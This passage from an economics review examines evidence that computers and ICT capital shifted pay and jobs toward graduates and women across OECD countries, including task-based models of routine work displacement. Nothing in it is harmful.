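| Instrument: US routine tasks | 1.38 (1.19) | −0.43 (2.36) |

Where ICT grew faster, pay shifted from people with a middling education to the highly educated. This fits the idea that computers take over routine work, much of which the middle group used to do. When Michaels and colleagues ran a simple regression for each country separately, the coefficient for the middle group was negative in all eleven, and the coefficient for the highly educated was positive in ten, with Japan again the exception. The results for continental Europe were similar even though pay gaps widened less there than in America or Britain, which is why they matter most for the argument about a common cause.

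The middle group's share still rose overall, but the coefficient of −0.65 implies that, at average ICT growth, it would have risen by about 1.2 points more without the association with ICT. The least educated group's share fell by 18.8 points, the largest change in the data. This fall has no clear connection with ICT, as the group's coefficient with controls is 0.18, with a standard error of 0.16.

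For each 1-point rise in ICT intensity, the total pay of highly educated workers grew by about 4.0 log points relative to that of the middle education group, with 3.1 points coming from hours and 0.9 from hourly wages. A larger supply of highly educated workers alone would not have raised their relative wages. There was some sign that wages adjusted more in the United States and hours more in continental Europe.

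### How large a share ICT accounts for

Michaels and colleagues concluded that technology could account for up to a quarter of the growth in the highly educated group's wage-bill share. Most of their estimates for ICT alone are lower. Multiplying the coefficient of 0.47 by the average rise in ICT intensity gives 0.86 points of the 10.0-point growth, or 8.5%. The figure is 13% without controls. Among the estimates with controls, it reaches 22% only when they use American ICT intensity in 1980 as an instrument, and two standard errors either side of that estimate span about 3% to 42%. In farming and manufacturing, ICT accounts for 14% of the growth and R&D for another 9%.

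These shares are much smaller than the 92% that Autor and colleagues' slope implies for American industries. Both figures depend partly on how computers and skill are measured, and the two calculations measure them differently. Computer use rose a lot in most American industries, so even a modest slope could "predict" nearly the whole trend. ICT intensity rose steeply in finance and telecommunications but by only a point or two in most other industries, so most of the trend is left in the constant.

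Trade explains little of the shift towards highly educated workers once the regression controls for R&D. Michaels and colleagues tested this in farming and manufacturing, for the nine countries with R&D data. Industries where imports and exports grew faster relative to value added shifted more towards the highly educated (coefficient 0.50, standard error 0.19). Adding R&D intensity in 1980 cut this coefficient to 0.11 (standard error 0.25). The coefficient on ICT fell much less, from 0.94 to 0.74, and stayed more than two standard errors above zero. In Autor and colleagues' 14 manufacturing industries, the coefficient on computers did not clearly hold up when R&D was added, so the larger sample better separates the effects of computers and research. Trade could still matter indirectly if foreign competition pushes firms to adopt new technology, a possibility that Michaels and colleagues left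 open.

### When every country looks alike

The case for ICT in particular weakened when Michaels and colleagues gave each industry its own constant, which removes whatever that industry has in common across countries. ICT then lost its statistical significance, as did every other variable.

Suppose ICT intensity rises by 10 points in British banks, by 4 points in Italian banks and not at all in either country's laundries. Graduates' share of pay rises by 12 points in both countries' banks and by 2 points in the laundries. The ordinary regression finds a positive slope because both ICT intensity and graduates' share of pay rose more in banks than in laundries. With industry constants, the regression compares British banks only with Italian banks, and it finds a slope of zero because graduates' share rose equally in both despite the difference in ICT.

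ICT may still have had an effect despite this result. National statisticians measure ICT capital imperfectly, and after industry averages are removed, much of the remaining variation may be measurement error, which biases the slope towards zero. But the result shows that the evidence comes from comparing a couple of dozen kinds of industry, and that the other countries mostly repeat the comparison. If banks everywhere have the same unmeasured reasons to hire graduates, standard errors that treat the 208 observations as independent are too small.

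Close similarity between the countries strengthens the case for a common cause, but it leaves fewer differences that could show what that cause was. One possible cause is deregulation. Many governments deregulated banking and telecommunications in these decades, and those industries had by far the largest increases in ICT. Deregulation can't be the whole explanation, because the association also holds within farming and manufacturing. Comparing whole countries helps only a little. Across the eleven, the correlation between the rise in ICT intensity and the rise in the highly educated group's share of pay is about 0.58, and Spain had the smallest rise in ICT but an above-average shift in pay.

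The instruments have the same limit. American ICT intensity in 1980 deals well with reverse causation outside the United States, because a Danish bank's hiring cannot have changed how much equipment American banks had that year. But it has the same value for banks in every country, so it also picks up anything else that banks share. The other instrument, the amount of routine work in each American industry, predicts ICT growth too weakly to be informative, as its standard errors show.

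Evidence from poorer countries points to a common cause that may predate the computers in these data. Berman and Machin studied factories in 18 middle-income countries and found that demand for skilled workers accelerated in the 1980s, mostly within industries, although the simplest trade theory predicts that opening up to trade should reduce relative demand for them in such countries. The industries that upgraded were the same ones that had upgraded in the United States in the 1960s, before the first microprocessor went on sale, and in the 1970s and 1980s.

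## Women's labour in OECD countries: which capital favours whom

After 1970, employers in rich countries bought cranes, lorries, presses and buildings as well as computers, and different kinds of capital may have raised demand for different workers. Weinberg argues that computers help women by making strength less important. If so, machines that still need a strong operator should not help women in the same way. Studies of women's labour across OECD countries therefore separate ICT capital from other capital.

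### Computers and other capital

Raveh (2015), in *Capital-Gender Complementarity*, estimated which types of capital are more complementary to women and which to men, using data on 12 OECD countries from 1970 to 2005. ICT capital was more complementary to women's labour, and other capital to men's. More ICT capital thus went with a higher female share of the wage bill, and more of other capital with a higher male share. Yet capital as a whole was, on average, more complementary to men. (The paper appeared in the journal Economics Bulletin, although Curtin University's repository wrongly places it in the far more selective American Economic Review.)

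A cost-share equation like the one for graduates shows how these results can fit together:

change in women's wage-bill share = a + b × change in log ICT capital + c × change in log other capital + error

In this equation, b is positive if ICT capital favours women, and c is negative if other capital favours men. Raveh found that other capital complements men more strongly than ICT capital complements women, so c is further from zero than b.

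In a hypothetical example, each doubling of ICT capital raises women's share by 1 percentage point and each doubling of other capital lowers it by 3. If both double, women's share falls by 2 points, so capital as a whole favours men. But the two kinds of capital did not grow at the same pace. In the American data of Autor and colleagues, office and computing machinery per worker grew almost eightfold in the 1980s. If ICT capital grows eightfold, women's share rises by 3 points. If other capital grows by half over the same period, it lowers their share by about 1.8 points. The net effect is a rise of about 1.2 points, even though a given percentage increase in other capital has three times as large an effect as the same increase in ICT capital.

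Galor and Weil (1996), in *The Gender Gap, Fertility, and Growth*, assumed that capital complements women's labour more than men's, because machines replace physical work more readily than mental work. In their model, women's relative wages rise as a country accumulates capital. Raveh's estimates support that assumption only for ICT capital and conflict with it for capital as a whole.

Both patterns held for workers at different skill levels and strengthened as skill rose. This is hard to explain by physical strength alone, since strength matters least in graduates' work. In Weinberg's US results, the largest effects were among workers without a college education, so the two studies differ on which women gained most.

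An increase in the supply of female labour could also explain Raveh's findings. If the women who took jobs after 1970 went mostly into offices and banks, which need computers more than heavy machinery, their arrival could have raised women's share and produced a positive b and a negative c without any change in demand.

### From a wage-bill share to a production function

Economists estimate a production function to work out what women would have earned if computers had stayed expensive, because a regression of wage-bill shares does not show this. A production function is an equation for how much firms can produce with given amounts of labour and capital. If firms pay each kind of worker what one more such worker would add to output, it also gives the wage of each kind of worker, so an economist can change the amount of ICT capital in the equation and recalculate pay.

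The model for this work is *Capital-Skill Complementarity and Inequality* by Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues (2000), who studied the American skill premium from 1963 to 1992. They counted college graduates as skilled, and they divided capital into structures, such as offices and factories, and equipment, which includes computers along with all other machinery. Their function combines the inputs in steps:

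output = F(structures, G(unskilled labour, H(equipment, skilled labour)))

H combines equipment and skilled labour into a single input, G combines that input with unskilled labour, and F adds buildings. Each step has its own elasticity of substitution. Krusell and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.67 between equipment and skilled labour, and 1.67 between equipment and unskilled labour. Employers can therefore replace unskilled workers with machines fairly easily, but they tend to need graduates and machines together.

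If each worker becomes neither more nor less efficient, the function implies that

change in log skill premium = −(1/1.67) × change in log(skilled/unskilled labour) + (1/0.67 − 1/1.67) × m × change in log(equipment/skilled labour)

where m is equipment's share of the income that equipment and skilled labour earn together. The first term is the effect of supply, which lowers the premium as graduates become more numerous. The second is the effect of complementarity, which raises the premium when equipment grows faster than the number of graduates.

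For example, suppose that m is a half and that over ten years skilled labour grows by 30 log points relative to unskilled labour. This increase in supply lowers the premium by 0.6 × 30, or 18 log points. If equipment grows by 40 log points relative to skilled labour, complementarity raises the premium by 0.9 × 0.5 × 40, also 18 log points, so the two large effects offset each other and the premium does not change. If equipment instead grew by 60 log points relative to skilled labour, the premium would rise by 9 log points.

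Krusell and colleagues found that changes in the observed amounts of labour and equipment could account for most of the movement in the American premium over those 30 years. The fit is impressive for such a simple model, but it rests on one country and about 30 yearly observations. Equipment grew throughout the period, so its effect is hard to distinguish from that of anything else that steadily raised demand for graduates. The function also does not distinguish computers from other equipment, such as tractors, or women from men.

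### Four groups of workers

Taniguchi and Yamada (2020), in *The Race between Technology and Woman*, extended the approach to four groups of workers, skilled and unskilled men and women, and separated ICT capital from other capital. Their production function includes that of Krusell and colleagues as a special case. They used a panel of industries in 11 OECD countries from 1980 to 2005 rather than one country's history. They estimated the function for broad sectors and combined the results into elasticities for the whole economy.

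Estimating such a function is difficult because wages and the number of workers influence each other. If banks want more skilled women, their pay and hours both rise. This stronger demand can offset the fall in relative wages that a larger number of skilled women would otherwise cause, so a simple regression could miss that effect. A similar problem affects ICT capital, since firms buy more of it when business is good.

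In their newest revision, from September 2024, Taniguchi and Yamada dealt with this by using population size in earlier years and the earlier price of ICT as instruments. The first affects how many workers are available, and the second affects how much ICT firms own. Previous versions used shift-share instruments, which combine a common trend with each unit's starting mix and need assumptions of their own.

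The new instruments have a weakness too. Computer prices fell in all these countries for much the same reasons, so a good deal of the variation is over time. Women's work experience and legal protection against discrimination were increasing over the same years. If the model does not account for such changes separately, the estimates for ICT may include part of their influence on women's pay.

The elasticities below measure how easily employers can replace each group with ICT capital. The last column, their inverse, gives the rise in a group's wage, relative to the cost of renting ICT equipment, when firms use 1% more ICT capital and the workforce stays the same.

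| Group | Elasticity of substitution with ICT capital | Rise in wage relative to ICT cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled men | 1.08 | 0.93% |
| Unskilled women | 1.05 | 0.95% |
| Skilled men | 0.99 | 1.01% |
| Skilled women | 0.76 | 1.32% |

The estimate for skilled women stands apart from those for the other three groups, which are close together. ICT capital favours women over men at both skill levels, but the estimates for unskilled women and men are so close (1.05 and 1.08) that a small error in either could remove or reverse the difference.

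The change in one group's wage relative to another's is the difference between their figures in the last column. This is 0.31% between skilled women and skilled men. Taniguchi and Yamada report 0.30%, a gap that rounding can explain, and 0.02% between unskilled women and unskilled men.

Suppose skilled men in a country earn $30 an hour and skilled women earn $21, or 70% as much. If the price of computers fell and firms bought enough to own 10% more ICT capital, skilled women's relative pay would rise by about 2.9%, to 72% of skilled men's. If unskilled women also started at 70% of unskilled men's pay, they would end up at 70.1%.

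The same elasticities imply that ICT capital widens the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers, especially among women. An extra 1% of ICT capital raises skilled women's pay by 0.36% relative to unskilled women's, but skilled men's by only 0.08% relative to unskilled men's. Cheaper computers can therefore narrow the average pay gap between women and men while widening the gap between female accountants and female cleaners. Taniguchi and Yamada conclude that advances in ICT contributed significantly to a narrower gender wage gap, a wider skill gap and a smaller share of national income for labour.

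### Why the gap among skilled workers barely narrowed

Taniguchi and Yamada estimated the contribution of ICT since 1980 by calculating how wages would have changed if the price of ICT had fallen as it did but nothing else had changed. In the 2023 version, cheaper ICT would have cut the gender wage gap by 46 points among skilled workers and 7.5 points among unskilled workers. The 2024 revision raised these figures to 49 and 10.

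Cheaper ICT would have narrowed the pay gap between skilled men and skilled women in the 11 countries by 49 log points. That is about as large as the entire gap in median earnings between American men and women working full-time in early 1979, which was about 48 log points. Yet the actual gap in the 11 countries barely fell.

Taniguchi and Yamada attribute this to the supply of skilled women, which grew much faster than that of skilled men as more women went to university and stayed in work. The faster growth pushed skilled women's relative wage down while ICT pushed it up, which is the race in the paper's title.

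In the imaginary country, 10% more ICT capital raised skilled women's pay from 70% to 72% of men's. If the number of skilled women relative to skilled men also grows by 10%, the extra supply lowers women's relative pay by about 3.2%, to just under 70%. This assumes an elasticity of substitution between skilled women and skilled men of 2.9, as Bhalotra and colleagues estimated for Mexico. The pay statistics would then show almost no change, even though employers' demand for skilled women has risen considerably.

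This account fits the evidence on quantities, because it is hard to see how so many more skilled women could have found work without a fall in relative pay unless demand for them had grown. It is less certain that ICT caused that growth. The 49-point narrowing is a model estimate, not an observed change. In the model, large estimated effects of ICT and supply cancel each other out, so if the true supply effect was smaller, a smaller ICT effect would fit the same flat pay gap.

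The figures are also only roughly consistent with each other. At a constant response of 0.30%, ICT capital would have to grow about fivefold to narrow the gap by 49 log points. For unskilled workers, at 0.02%, it would have to grow more than fiftyfold to narrow the gap by 10 points. The responses presumably vary between industries and over time, so multiplying the economy-wide elasticities by the growth of ICT capital is unlikely to reproduce the counterfactual.

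Nedelkoska and colleagues reached a very different answer for the United States, where computers seemed to widen the gap on balance. Part of the disagreement comes from what each method compares. Their comparison of occupations captures the faster pay growth in computerised jobs that men already held, but misses any gain that women in all occupations share. A production function with four groups counts an engineer and a schoolteacher as the same kind of worker if both have degrees and are of the same sex.

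Neither method deals well with the large part of women's pay growth that Nedelkoska and colleagues could not link to computers. They left it unexplained, but a model of the whole economy has to attribute such growth to something, and could easily attribute it to ICT capital, which grew fast throughout. The direction of the result in *The Race between Technology and Woman* is more credible than its size. Raveh also found that ICT favours women, especially among skilled workers, but this gives the direction only limited support because the two studies cover mostly the same years and a similar number of rich countries.

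### Younger and older women since 2010

The data in both studies end in 2005 and do not separate women by age. Albinowski and Lewandowski (2022), in *The Impact of ICT and Robots on Labour Market Outcomes*, covered 14 European countries from 2010 to 2018 and divided workers into eight groups by age and sex. Their wage data come from a European Union survey in which firms report wages. The sample has 21.2 million worker records from 2010, 2014 and 2018 but excludes firms with fewer than ten employees.

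The unit of comparison is an industry in one country, with about 22 industries per country. For each group of workers, Albinowski and Lewandowski estimated

change in group's share = b × change in ICT capital per worker + c × change in robots per 1,000 workers + controls + constant for each country and period + error

The share is the group's share of either employment or the wage bill, and each change covers four years. ICT capital and robots are divided by the number of workers in 2010, so that an industry that cut staff would not appear to have bought more machines. The controls are the group's education relative to the industry average and the industry's involvement in international supply chains. The constants account for nationwide changes, such as a later retirement age.

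To guard against reverse causation, Albinowski and Lewandowski used the growth of ICT capital and robots in the same industry in other European countries as instruments. A Spanish insurer's staffing problems, for example, should have little influence on what Finnish insurers buy. But like the American instrument that Michaels and colleagues used, these instruments also reflect anything else that an industry has in common across countries.

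The table gives their estimates with these instruments, in percentage points. The ICT effects are for an additional €1,000 of ICT capital per worker, and the robot effects are for one more robot per 1,000 workers. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Group | ICT: share of employment | ICT: share of wage bill | Robots: share of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women 20–29 | 0.130 (0.067) | 0.115 (0.054) | 0.250 (0.085) |
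| Women 30–49 | 0.196 (0.106) | 0.212 (0.105) | 0.095 (0.089) |
| Women 50–59 | −0.004 (0.066) | 0.032 (0.065) | −0.036 (0.055) |
| Women 60 and over | −0.208 (0.055) | −0.180 (0.050) | −0.168 (0.075) |
| Men 20–29 | 0.007 (0.077) | 0.020 (0.063) | −0.113 (0.077) |
| Men 30–49 | −0.116 (0.119) | −0.148 (0.141) | −0.310 (0.156) |
| Men 50–59 | −0.105 (0.089) | −0.120 (0.109) | 0.148 (0.093) |
| Men 60 and over | 0.074 (0.046) | 0.096 (0.051) | 0.042 (0.041) |

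ICT raised the wage-bill shares of women under 50 and lowered the share of women aged 60 and over. The abstract reports that ICT and robots reduced the share of prime-aged men (30 to 49), but only the estimate for robots is statistically significant, and the estimate for ICT is smaller than its standard error.

The loss for older women is the most robust of the ICT results. The estimate is −0.188 without the controls for education and supply chains, and −0.197 when Albinowski and Lewandowski use a single eight-year change instead of two four-year ones. The gain for women in their twenties is fragile, falling from 0.130 to 0.031 when the eight-year change is used, while the gain for women aged 30 to 49 grows from 0.196 to 0.315.

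The estimates with instruments are also two to four times as large as those from simple regressions for the three groups of women whose shares changed. For women aged 60 and over, the simple regression estimate is −0.047. The difference between the two sets of estimates could come from errors in measuring ICT capital or from an instrument that reflects trends common to an industry throughout Europe.

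Even the larger estimates imply small changes. ICT capital per worker grew by an average of €315 every four years, or €630 over the eight-year period. That growth lowered the employment share of women aged 60 and over by about 0.13 percentage points, from an average of 3.9%. Adding up the four groups of women suggests that ICT raised women's share of the wage bill by about 0.11 points. By comparison, in the 17 countries that Olivetti and Petrongolo studied, women's share of hours rose by about 2 points every eight years between 1970 and 2005. If the estimates are right, ICT affected which women had jobs in these years more than it affected the number of women employed.

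Albinowski and Lewandowski found no effect of ICT or robots on relative wages that was significant at the 5% level. This is compatible with the large effects on pay implied by Taniguchi and Yamada's estimates, because the two designs measure different things. As with graduates in the American regressions, any rise in young women's pay spreads across industries as workers move between them, so the regression constants absorb it. A model of the whole economy can capture such a rise.

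Older women may have lost ground because their skills suited earlier technology. Albinowski and Lewandowski found that ICT harmed women aged 60 and over in cognitive occupations, where their ICT skills were relatively low. Older workers also have fewer years to benefit from learning a new system. Men over 50 did not lose from robots, possibly because long-serving employees are harder to dismiss, although this protection evidently did not help older women.

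Differences in occupation explain less. In 2010, 29% of women aged 60 and over worked in routine cognitive occupations, such as clerical jobs, compared with 16% of men of that age. The replacement of clerks by computers does not easily explain the older women's losses, because 47% of women in their twenties also worked in routine cognitive occupations, and these younger women's share of the wage bill rose where ICT capital grew. Among women under 50, the gains were concentrated in non-routine manual work, which for women mostly means personal services and cleaning. Albinowski and Lewandowski suggest that even these jobs may now require some basic computer skills.

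## What computers change in the work itself

The regressions so far link computers to demand for groups such as graduates or women, without showing why a computer would make an employer want more of them. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, proposed a testable explanation. Because computers follow rules, they should replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and make people more productive in tasks that do not. Routine work should therefore have declined most where computers spread fastest, even among workers with the same schooling.

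### Tasks that a program can carry out

A task is routine in this sense if a programmer can write down every step in advance, regardless of how hard people find it. A mainframe could easily add up a thousand invoices, which was tedious work for a clerk, but reading messy handwriting on a cheque, which clerks did easily, was very hard to computerise.

| Kind of task | Examples | Predicted effect of computers | Job rating used as the measure |
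|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation | Replace workers | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards |
| Routine manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Replace workers | Finger dexterity |
| Non-routine analytic | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis | Complement workers | Mathematics required |
| Non-routine interactive | Persuading, managing | Complement workers | Directing, controlling and planning activities |
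| Non-routine manual | Cleaning, truck driving | Little effect | Coordination of eyes, hands and feet |

Software that learns from examples had played little part in computerisation by 2003, so the predictions apply only to computers that follow written instructions.

Autor, Levy and Murnane expressed the idea as a production function:

output = (routine labour + computers)^(1−β) × (non-routine labour)^β

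The plus sign means that people and computers are interchangeable in routine work, so pay for a unit of routine work falls as fast as the price of computing. β is the share of income that goes to non-routine work. If β is a half and computing becomes 10% cheaper, pay for routine work also falls by 10%. Firms buy more computing, until there is about 23% more routine input for each unit of non-routine work, as when a lawyer can search every past case instead of a few. This makes non-routine work more productive, and its pay rises by about 11%.

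Some workers who were only slightly better off in routine jobs now switch to non-routine ones. Fewer people do routine tasks, although the economy gets more routine work done. Graduates gain in this model because Autor, Levy and Murnane assume that graduates have an advantage in non-routine work.

### Did routine work decline where computers spread?

The ratings come from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which government examiners assessed more than 12,000 jobs. Autor, Levy and Murnane converted them into percentiles of the 1960 workforce, so the average for every task in 1960 is 50.

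According to the model, industries with the most routine work should buy the most computers. Among 140 industries, those with a 10-point higher share of routine tasks in 1960 had computer use about 13 percentage points higher in 1997. But routine work in 1960 accounts for only 10% of the variation in how much industries computerised.

The next table shows how tasks changed in industries where computer use rose faster between 1984 and 1997. Each figure is the extra change in a task, in percentiles per decade, for every additional 10-point rise in computer use per decade. Standard errors are in brackets.

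| Task | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | 0.75 (0.53) | 0.91 (0.42) | 1.40 (0.50) | 1.20 (0.47) |
| Non-routine interactive | 0.76 (0.66) | 1.08 (0.57) | 1.72 (0.63) | 1.48 (0.55) |
| Routine cognitive | −0.39 (0.45) | −1.10 (0.54) | −1.39 (0.57) | −1.76 (0.55) |
| Routine manual | 0.42 (0.35) | −0.66 (0.48) | −0.59 (0.56) | −2.47 (0.58) |

All the estimates from the 1970s onwards have the predicted sign, and none of the 1960s estimates is statistically significant. This seems to fit the prediction better than the 1960s result for graduates does. But for analytic tasks, the 1960s slope is about half as large as the 1980s one, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence of a break is clearer for routine tasks, especially routine manual work, where the slope changed from slightly positive to strongly negative.

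The results also depend on the choice of ratings. When Autor, Levy and Murnane combined each rating with similar ones, the link with interactive tasks was already significant in the 1960s, and the link with routine cognitive tasks became significant only in the 1990s.

About 92% of the computer-related decline in routine cognitive work between 1980 and 1998 took place within groups of people with the same level of education. A shift towards college graduates, who do less routine work, therefore does not explain most of the fall in routine tasks. High school graduates in fast-computerising industries moved out of routine jobs and into jobs with more planning and supervision.

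Tasks also changed within occupations. In 1976 the Department of Labor's careers handbook described secretaries as people who type, take shorthand and deal with callers. By 2000 its description included training new staff and doing research on the internet. Across 470 occupations, examiners recorded larger falls in routine cognitive work and larger increases in interactive work between 1977 and 1991 where computer use rose faster. Routine manual work showed no such link. Accounting for changes in the share of graduates or women in an occupation made little difference to these results.

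The examiners chose occupations to reassess partly because they expected them to have changed, so supporting evidence from a different source is useful. *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2017) used the text of job advertisements from 1960 to 2000 and found that changes within occupations contributed at least as much to the decline of routine tasks as shifts of employment between occupations did.

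### From tasks to the demand for graduates

Autor, Levy and Murnane estimated how much computer-related changes in tasks explain the rise in demand for college workers. They first estimated how the college share of jobs varies with the tasks in an industry or occupation. They then calculated how much the changes in tasks would have raised that share, and compared the result with the demand index.

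| Period and changes counted | Demand growth predicted from computers, log points a year | Demand index, σ = 1.4 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1998, between occupations only | 0.76 | 3.86 | 20% |
| 1980–1998, between and within occupations | 2.29 | 3.81 | 60% |

The paper's abstract gives the share as 60% for 1970–1998, but the calculation supports that figure only for 1980–1998. The share for this shorter period could be around 90% if σ is zero. That matches the first step's assumption that employers do not respond to relative pay, but it is unrealistic.

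A larger problem is that people's tasks changed less than the computer estimates predict. All the recorded task changes from 1980 to 1998, whatever their cause, imply demand growth of only 1.51 log points a year, or 40% of the index. For example, computers should have raised the mathematics needed within occupations, but on average the ratings fell slightly. Either something offset part of the effect of computers or the regressions overstate it. Autor, Levy and Murnane call the exercise "primarily illustrative", because it treats computerisation as imposed on industries from outside, when industries chose to computerise.

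### Why women did not lose out

The task model seems to predict that computers would harm women, who held most of the clerical jobs that computers replaced. *Automation and Gender* (Cortés, Feng and colleagues, 2023) ranks American occupations by how much routine work they involve relative to manual and abstract work. In 1980, 44% of women and 26% of men worked in the most routine third of jobs. If all jobs paid the same at first, and computers then cut pay in those routine jobs by 10% while nobody changed jobs, women's average pay would fall by 4.4% and men's by 2.6%, so the gender wage gap would widen.

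The gap narrowed, and women's work changed far more than men's. The figures below are percentiles of the 1960 distribution. They come from Autor, Levy and Murnane's averages and reflect only movement between occupations.

| Task | Women, 1970–1980 | Women, 1980–1998 | Men, 1970–1980 | Men, 1980–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | +7.4 | +10.1 | +1.8 | +2.7 |
| Non-routine interactive | +13.7 | +19.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
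| Routine cognitive | −0.2 | −13.2 | −0.8 | −3.4 |
| Routine manual | 0.0 | −11.1 | −0.1 | −1.8 |

Economists have offered three explanations for why women gained from computers: jobs required less physical strength, the loss of routine office work pushed women into better jobs, and employers came to value interpersonal skills more.

### Less need for strength

If computers helped women by reducing the need for strength, women should have gained most in jobs that used to be physically demanding, and Weinberg's regressions suggest that they did. But a reduced need for strength cannot easily explain why women moved out of routine office work, or why their largest gain was in jobs that involve planning and directing.

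The timing also indicates that at least some of the decline in manual work had causes other than computers. Autor, Levy and Murnane have no measure of strength, but their rating for the coordination of eyes, hands and feet is high in some physical jobs. Its average fell by 3.0 percentiles in the 1960s, before computers were common, by 2.3 and 2.6 in the next two decades, and by 0.6 per decade after 1990.

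### The loss of routine office work

The second explanation is that women's exposure to computers helped them, because as clerical jobs disappeared, women who would have taken them trained for professional work instead. If so, women should have left routine work faster than men, and moved up into professional work more in places that started with more routine jobs.

West German data support the first part. Black and Spitz-Oener (2010), in *Explaining women's success*, directly measured the tasks in women's and men's jobs from 1979 to 1999. Women's analytic and interactive tasks increased relative to men's, but the most notable difference was a sharp fall in women's routine tasks. Men's routine tasks changed little, according to Black and Spitz-Oener's 2007 working paper.

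These task changes account for a "substantial fraction" of the narrowing of the West German gender wage gap. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2018), in *The "End of Men" and Rise of Women in the High-Skilled Labor Market*, put that fraction at about half. This estimate covers all the task changes, including any that computers did not cause. Black and Spitz-Oener conclude only that technology drove the changes at least in part.

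Cortés and colleagues tested the second part by comparing 722 US commuting zones, groups of counties linked by travel to work, from 1980 to 2017. The share of workers in routine occupations ranged from about 20% to 40% across zones. To avoid picking up recent local changes, they used each zone's 1950 industry mix as an instrument for its routine share.

Zones with more routine work lost more of it over the following decade. Women there left clerical and retail jobs, and their estimated shift into professional and technical jobs was almost twice as large as men's. Men left production and craft jobs and were more likely than women to move into lower-skilled work that is hard to automate, such as transport and construction. Some people of both sexes left the labour force.

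Women's and men's occupations became more alike as a result. Economists measure segregation by the share of women who would have to change occupation for the two sexes to have the same spread of jobs. This share fell by about 1 percentage point more per decade in a zone at the 80th percentile for routine work in 1980 than in one at the 20th, which is a large difference given that the average fall was 1.9 points per decade. Between 1950 and 1980, segregation had if anything increased more in the routine zones, which suggests that the later result does not simply continue an old trend.

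The comparison does not follow individuals, so it cannot show where a particular displaced worker went. A zone's figures would look much the same whether a secretary retrained as an accountant or retired and her daughter became one. Cortés and colleagues found changes within and between generations. College completion among people aged 25 to 34 also rose more in the routine zones, particularly for women, so part of the adjustment came through education before people started work.

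Displacement also cannot have started women's move into better jobs, because in the 1970s their average for interactive tasks rose by 13.7 percentiles while their routine tasks hardly changed. Falling barriers to the professions and women's growing education are likelier explanations for that decade. Cortés and colleagues also note that women later left clerical work in larger numbers than its routine content would predict. Without the changes of the 1970s, a woman who lost a typing job in 1985 would have had fewer good jobs to move to.

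### A higher value on interpersonal skill

The third explanation is that employers came to want more social skills, such as communication and reading emotions, in which psychological research suggests women have an average advantage. If computers take over the paperwork, dealing with people makes up more of the remaining work, and women should gain most in jobs where these skills become more important.

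Borghans, ter Weel and Weinberg (2014), in *People Skills and the Labor-Market Outcomes of Underrepresented Groups*, studied Britain, Germany and the United States. They found that the importance of people skills in American jobs grew faster between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, which can help explain why the gender wage gap narrowed in those years. The 2013 version by ter Weel, Borghans and Weinberg applies the same reasoning to the pay gap between Black and white Americans, which stopped narrowing at that time. They argue that prejudice and cultural differences make interaction across racial lines harder, so more emphasis on people skills would not have helped Black workers.

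The explanation is attractive because it accounts for two different trends, but it relies on a single period of acceleration, when much else was changing. The approach also fixes each occupation's tasks at their 1977 level, as Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu point out, so it can show that jobs involving people grew, but not that a given job came to involve people more.

That difference matters because women's gains in the best jobs occurred within occupations. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu compared American college graduates in 1980 and 2016.

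| Graduates aged 20–64 | 1980 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Men in cognitive occupations | 66.2% | 62.1% |
| Women in cognitive occupations | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| Men in the best-paid tenth of jobs | 30.7% | 25.0% |
| Women in the best-paid tenth of jobs | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| Women's share of graduates in the best-paid tenth | 13.5% | 31.8% |

Cognitive occupations include managers, doctors and software engineers. Women became more likely to hold these jobs even though the number of female graduates more than tripled, from 8.9 to 31.6 million, while the number of male graduates only doubled. The growth of occupations that already employed many women explains none of the rise in women's share of graduates in the best-paid tenth. If only the sizes of occupations had changed, that share would have fallen slightly, to 12.5%.

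Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu ranked occupations by the importance of social skills in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and again in its successor, O*NET. High-paying and cognitive occupations moved up the ranking, and women's share increased most in these same occupations. The pay associated with social skills also rose between 1980 and 2000, which suggests that employers wanted more of them. There would be no obvious reason for that pay to rise if women's arrival had merely led examiners to notice social skills more often.

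Even so, the same pattern could partly reflect a larger decline in discrimination in well-paid jobs, or a change in women's and men's relative abilities. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu think all three explanations probably played a role. The West German evidence fits their account poorly, because women caught up with men in interactive tasks mainly in less skilled jobs, and the trends for highly educated women and men did not differ significantly.

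The evidence that computers raised the value of social skills is weaker still, though the rise may well have helped women. Interactive tasks increased more in American industries that computerised faster, but when Autor, Levy and Murnane looked at women separately, the association was not statistically significant. The link between computerisation and the fall in routine tasks was significant for both sexes. Their interactive rating also measures planning and directing, which are not the same as empathy or communication. Of the three explanations, the loss of routine office work has the best-documented link to computers, but it needs one of the others, or women's growing education, to explain why women moved up instead of down.

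### More demand for the skilled, or less for routine workers?

An insurance office pays its underwriters $18 an hour and its clerks $12, a ratio of 1.5. If new software makes the underwriters more productive and their pay rises to $24 while the clerks still earn $12, the ratio rises to 2. It also rises to 2 if the software does the clerks' filing and their pay falls to $9 while the underwriters still earn $18. If employment also changes in the same proportions in both cases, the demand index from earlier sections can't distinguish a gain for one group from a loss for the other.

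In the model of Autor, Levy and Murnane, computers replace workers in routine tasks and complement those in non-routine ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, emphasise displacement. For each group of American workers, they measured how much of its routine work was in industries where automation had reduced labour's share of income. Their preferred measure uses the adoption of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery, which account for 45% of the changes in industries' labour shares from 1987 to 2016.

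In their main regressions, this displacement explains 50–70% of the changes in relative wages between groups since 1980. That share cannot be attributed to computers alone, because the measure of displacement includes robots and other dedicated machinery. In OECD countries, the middle-educated group had losses where ICT grew faster. This fits displacement better than a general preference for more educated workers, which should have hurt the least educated most.

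Inflation-adjusted pay would help to separate the two mechanisms. Other workers' pay should hold steady or rise if computers only make skilled workers more productive, but it can fall if computers displace routine workers. Comparing people with the same education would also help. Displacement could make a high school graduate who keeps ledgers fall behind one who drives a van, whereas a general rise in demand for college graduates gives no reason to expect that gap.

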